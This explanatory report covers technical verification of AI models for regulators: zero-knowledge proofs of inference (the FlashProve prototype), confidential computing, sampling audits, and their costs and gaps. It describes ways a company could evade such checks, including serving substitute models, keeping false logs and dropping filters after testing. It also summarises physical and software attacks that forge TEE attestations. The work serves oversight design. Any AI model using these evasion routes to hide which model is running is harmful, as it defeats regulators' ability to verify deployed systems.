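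Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues' forecast for data centres is more hopeful, but it relies on a jointly verified site and specialised monitoring hardware that governments would have to pay for and agree to host. It is therefore compatible with Scher and Thiergart's doubts about what is possible now. Scher and Thiergart also point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology if governments give them more access, but that would expose the secrets the cluster is supposed to protect.

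A government checking its own companies has an easier task. Both sides can buy the same chips from a supplier they already use, and a chip maker is unlikely to be helping the company cheat. The government mainly needs to stop the files from leaking, and a locked room on the company's premises might be enough. A regulator could start with one segment of an old model, whose secrets have lost much of their value, and let independent experts try to steal the files or fake the result.

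Developers can commit to their training records before anyone builds a cluster. Shavit suggests that companies publish fingerprints of the records from their large training runs, which would reveal almost nothing if they took the precautions described above. If a company also kept the files, a cluster built in 2030 could check a model trained today, and the company couldn't rewrite the records in the meantime without being caught. The fingerprints wouldn't prove that the company had no other models.

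## Proving which model is running without showing its weights

A company could pass an audit of its training run, submit the finished model for safety tests, and then sell a different one. The substitute might be a cheaper model, a compressed copy, or a later version that nobody outside the company has tested. An outside evaluator can't currently confirm that customers are getting the model it tested (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

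An inspector could compare the weights of the two models, but would then hold a copy that someone might steal. Comparing fingerprints of the two files would keep the weights secret, but the company could present the right file while running a different one on its chips. Comparing answers doesn't settle the question either, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes judging a model by its output alone as unreliable.

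There are two more promising approaches. A zero-knowledge proof gives mathematical evidence that a particular set of weights produced a reply, but it takes a lot of computation. Confidential computing relies on the hardware to report what software it is running, so the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever controls the building.

### How FlashProve works

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. A FlashProve check has four steps.

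1. The company running the model publishes a commitment to its weights. Calculating this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the company has to do it again.

2. Someone the customer trusts confirms which model the commitment belongs to. This could be the evaluator that tested the model, if it asked for proofs during its tests.

3. After the model answers a request, the company generates a proof that the committed weights produced that reply.

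4. The customer or a regulator checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, using an ordinary processor. If the text came from a different model, the check fails.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 10¹² steps. A verifier could instead choose a list of 10,000 random numbers, r, and check whether

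A × (B × r) = C × r

That takes about 3 × 10⁸ steps, roughly 3,300 times fewer. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the company had to state C before it knew r.

This simple check would still show the verifier the weights, because they are among the numbers in the tables. A zero-knowledge proof hides them. In proofs of FlashProve's general type, the company encodes the whole calculation as a long record, mixed with random numbers, in which one false step causes errors almost everywhere. It then commits to the record, and the commitment determines which few entries it must reveal, so it can't pick convenient ones. The revealed entries don't give away the weights. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the system relies on hash functions, the formulas used to make fingerprints, which Anthropic says should also protect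 it against quantum computers.

### What the proofs cost

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only about 17 billion of those weights for each token.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
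| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds using 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds using one |
| Data the customer downloads once per commitment | About 6.5 MB |
| GPU time needed for proving | 72 to 94 times that of ordinary processing |

The speed of 110 tokens per second comes from proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Razzaq gives only 17 tokens per second for one request at a time, so a customer who wanted a 1,024-token request proved on its own would wait about a minute.

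According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic's baseline for the 72-fold figure was the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needed to process text as a prompt. Models process a prompt faster than they generate a reply, because they can process many tokens at once but usually generate them one at a time. Proving therefore probably takes less than 72 times as much GPU time as processing a customer's prompt and generating the reply.

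Even so, FlashProve proves a single request about 900 times faster than an earlier system, VerInf, though the two systems may not have used equivalent hardware. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *NanoZK* (2026), published in March, measured proofs for only small pieces of a language model and projected its system's speed on GPT-2.

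The closest competitor, Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* says Attestable described its August figures as early results from a single H100. Attestable's system can handle about 16,000 tokens at a time, many more than FlashProve. Attestable hasn't published its code, but Anthropic has, so outsiders can test Anthropic's claims on a model with downloadable weights.

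Neither system is ready for everyday use. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's replies, and rated the technology "Requires R&D". FlashProve is evidence against that rating, but not enough to overturn it. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research project and hasn't announced plans to use it for Claude.

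### Proving one reply in a thousand

A company can reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of its replies. If it proves one in 1,000 at 72 times the normal cost, then

extra GPU time = 1/1,000 × 72 = 7.2%

At 94 times the normal cost, the extra is 9.4 per cent.

Suppose a company answers a million requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long including the reply. It would have to generate proofs for 1,000 of them, which would take one H100 about two and a half hours. The proofs would fill 19 gigabytes, and a regulator could check them one after another in less than five hours on a single computer.

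If the company had used the wrong model for 1 per cent of its replies, the regulator would almost certainly catch it that day. At 0.1 per cent, the chance of catching it would be about 63 per cent. A single altered reply would have only a one in 1,000 chance of being sampled. Sampling therefore suits a regulator looking for widespread substitution much better than a customer worried about one important answer.

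As with re-execution of training, the regulator should draw the sample only after the company has committed to its records, in this case the day's prompts and replies. FlashProve allows this because it generates proofs after the model has answered.

A dishonest company could still keep a false log, for example by sending customers replies from a cheap model, then running the same prompts through the approved model and logging those answers. Customers therefore need a way to confirm that the replies they received are in the log, such as a signed receipt. Running both models would cost more than running only the approved one, so this trick would appeal more to a company trying to hide an unapproved model than to one trying to save money.

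Sampling creates a privacy problem too, because a regulator using FlashProve needs the prompt and the reply to check a proof. The company could sample only from customers who had agreed in advance to share theirs, but it would then know whose requests might be checked and could cheat on the rest. Customers could instead check their own proofs and report any failures. *NanoZK* describes an option to hide the prompt from the verifier, but no such system hides it from the company that runs the model.

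### What a proof doesn't cover

The most restrictive limit is length. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including the prompt. Many conversations are longer, and an AI agent working on software can process hundreds of times as much text.

A company would also have to change how its model runs. FlashProve covers a version that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring next token, while most commercial models use numbers with fractional parts and choose partly at random. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies generated in the usual way matched the whole-number version's output at every token. An honest company would therefore fail a strict check unless it served that version to its customers.

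FlashProve offers a looser check that allows some differences, but passing it doesn't show how the text was produced. The more differences a regulator allows, the easier it is to pass off a similar model as the approved one. The 7 per cent estimate also leaves out any speed or quality a company would lose by switching versions.

Anthropic's tests used weights that a third party had compressed to four bits each. Compression changes the weights, so the commitment for the compressed model won't match the last copy saved during training. A regulator that had audited the training run by re-execution would still need evidence that the company had produced the compressed model from that copy.

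FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. That doesn't matter for Llama, whose design is public, but a company with a secret design would have to show it to whoever checked the proofs. It could limit the exposure by letting only a regulator check them, though customers would then have to trust the regulator's result. Infobae adds that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left for later work. A company could make that time harder for outsiders to measure by generating its proofs in batches and releasing them at fixed times.

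The software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish the security of the method and of a slow version of the verifier. The faster verifier agreed with the slow one on every test, but its security hasn't been proved. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean proofs and the working code all describe exactly the same system. No one has formally checked the program that generates the proofs. Regulators have a reason to pay for an audit because a bug in the verifier might let a false proof pass, and companies have one because a bug in the program that generates proofs might leak the weights.

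Companies may want this technology for themselves. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that it can help a developer detect insiders tampering with a model in use. A regulator could therefore benefit from work that developers pay for anyway.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses security features that Intel, AMD and Nvidia build into their chips. The part of a machine they protect is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

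1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key for signing messages, and publishes what others need to recognise the signature.

2. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.

3. The chip signs a certificate containing the fingerprint. This is called attestation.

4. A customer or verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

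5. If they match, the customer sends an encrypted prompt, or the developer sends the key that unlocks its weights. The hardware encrypts data in the server's main memory and on its way to the AI chip, so the owner of the machine can't simply read it.

The approved software can also take a fingerprint of the weights when it loads them and add it to the certificate. The verifier then learns which model is running without seeing the weights, and the model can run at close to its normal speed.

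In 2024, researchers including staff at Phala, which sells confidential computing, measured how much the technique slows Nvidia's H100 chip. The slowdown was below 7 per cent for most typical requests. Most of it came from moving encrypted data in and out of the chip, so it was nearly zero for the largest models they tested, which spend more of their time calculating. Confidential computing can therefore cover every reply for about as much extra GPU time as FlashProve needs to cover one in 1,000. But the models tested fitted on a single chip, while frontier models run on many, and the links between them need protection too. Nvidia says that its newer Blackwell chips run at almost full speed with confidential computing turned on.

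A TEE can also keep a test secret from the company that made the model. This matters to governments because a good test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information. In 2025 a team at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 without either side showing the other its material. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a similar trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret model. These pilots show that the basic procedure works, but the models were already public, so nobody had much reason to attack the system.

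Anthropic has published an early design for running its own models this way, to protect both its weights and its users' data.

### How attackers have got around it

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could forge certificates, including ones that seem to show Nvidia's AI chips running in protected mode. Two other physical attacks on TEEs, one by some of the same researchers, had become public a few weeks earlier.

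Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these features to withstand physical attacks. Nvidia said that physical security at the site would reduce the risk. Those replies may satisfy a business that rents computers from a reputable cloud company and mainly fears hackers. They are much less reassuring to a verifier, because the company it is checking may own the building and has unlimited time alone with the machines.

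Attackers have also found easier routes through software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Andrew Miller, 2026) describes breaches at two providers in November 2026. At Phala, attackers reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside the TEE to run malicious code there.

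The NEAR AI breach shows that a verifier can't rely on a certificate alone, because it can correctly identify software that has a serious flaw. Another company, teemoon, had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July and had warned that some controls needed no password, but it missed the two faults that the attacker used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying the two companies' systems. His own volunteer review of a related service and three others all missed a flaw that another researcher later reported.

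Verifiers could require regular professional audits and a public record of every certificate, so they could later check what was running on a given day. They could also reject certificates from machines in developer mode. None of this would help against a company that had extracted a key and could forge certificates, so verifiers would also have to guard the machines with seals, cameras or staff from both sides.

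### Whom the verifier has to trust

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's manufacturer | No | Yes, to build the chip properly and protect its keys |
| Whoever controls the building | No | Yes, unless both sides guard the machines |
| Whoever wrote and checked the software | Yes, for the verifier | Yes, for everything inside the TEE |
| Whoever says which model the fingerprint belongs to | Yes | Yes |

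Rival states would find the first two rows the hardest to accept. China's internet regulator has already accused Nvidia of selling chips with hidden functions, so China would be unlikely to trust an Nvidia chip's report about an American model. The United States would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, each state could check the proof about the other's model on its own computers, using software its own experts had written. It wouldn't matter what chips the developer used or who had access to them.

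A government checking its own companies has less reason to avoid confidential computing. It probably trusts the chip maker already, and it can send inspectors to the building or have the tests run somewhere else. It could also use confidential computing for every reply and, once zero-knowledge proofs can handle longer texts, ask for proofs of a small sample of replies.

### Which objections these methods answer

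Zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing are most effective against the objection that a verifier might lose a copy of the weights or let someone steal it, because with either method the verifier never needs a copy. Confidential computing can also make it harder to steal the weights from the developer, while a zero-knowledge proof gives no protection against that.

A company that wants to hide its architecture still has a reasonable objection to FlashProve. Confidential computing can only partly address this objection, because someone has to read the approved software, which usually contains the design. The company might agree to let an independent laboratory check the code and publish only its fingerprint.

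Neither method determines what the tests should measure. If a test misses a dangerous ability, a valid proof shows only that customers are using the model that passed that test. A proof also doesn't cover the filters a company puts around its model, so the company could remove one after the tests and still produce valid proofs. A TEE could cover the filters too, if the verifier included them in the approved software.

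The biggest gap in these proofs is that they don't cover undeclared models. A company can prove which model produced every reply it sells and still use a more powerful model internally, on other machines, without producing any proofs. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, and according to Razzaq they could be used to confirm that hardware is answering requests. A large log of proven replies would account for some of a data centre's chip time, since producing the replies requires running the model. But the verifier would still need a complete list of the company's chips and a good estimate of how efficiently they work.
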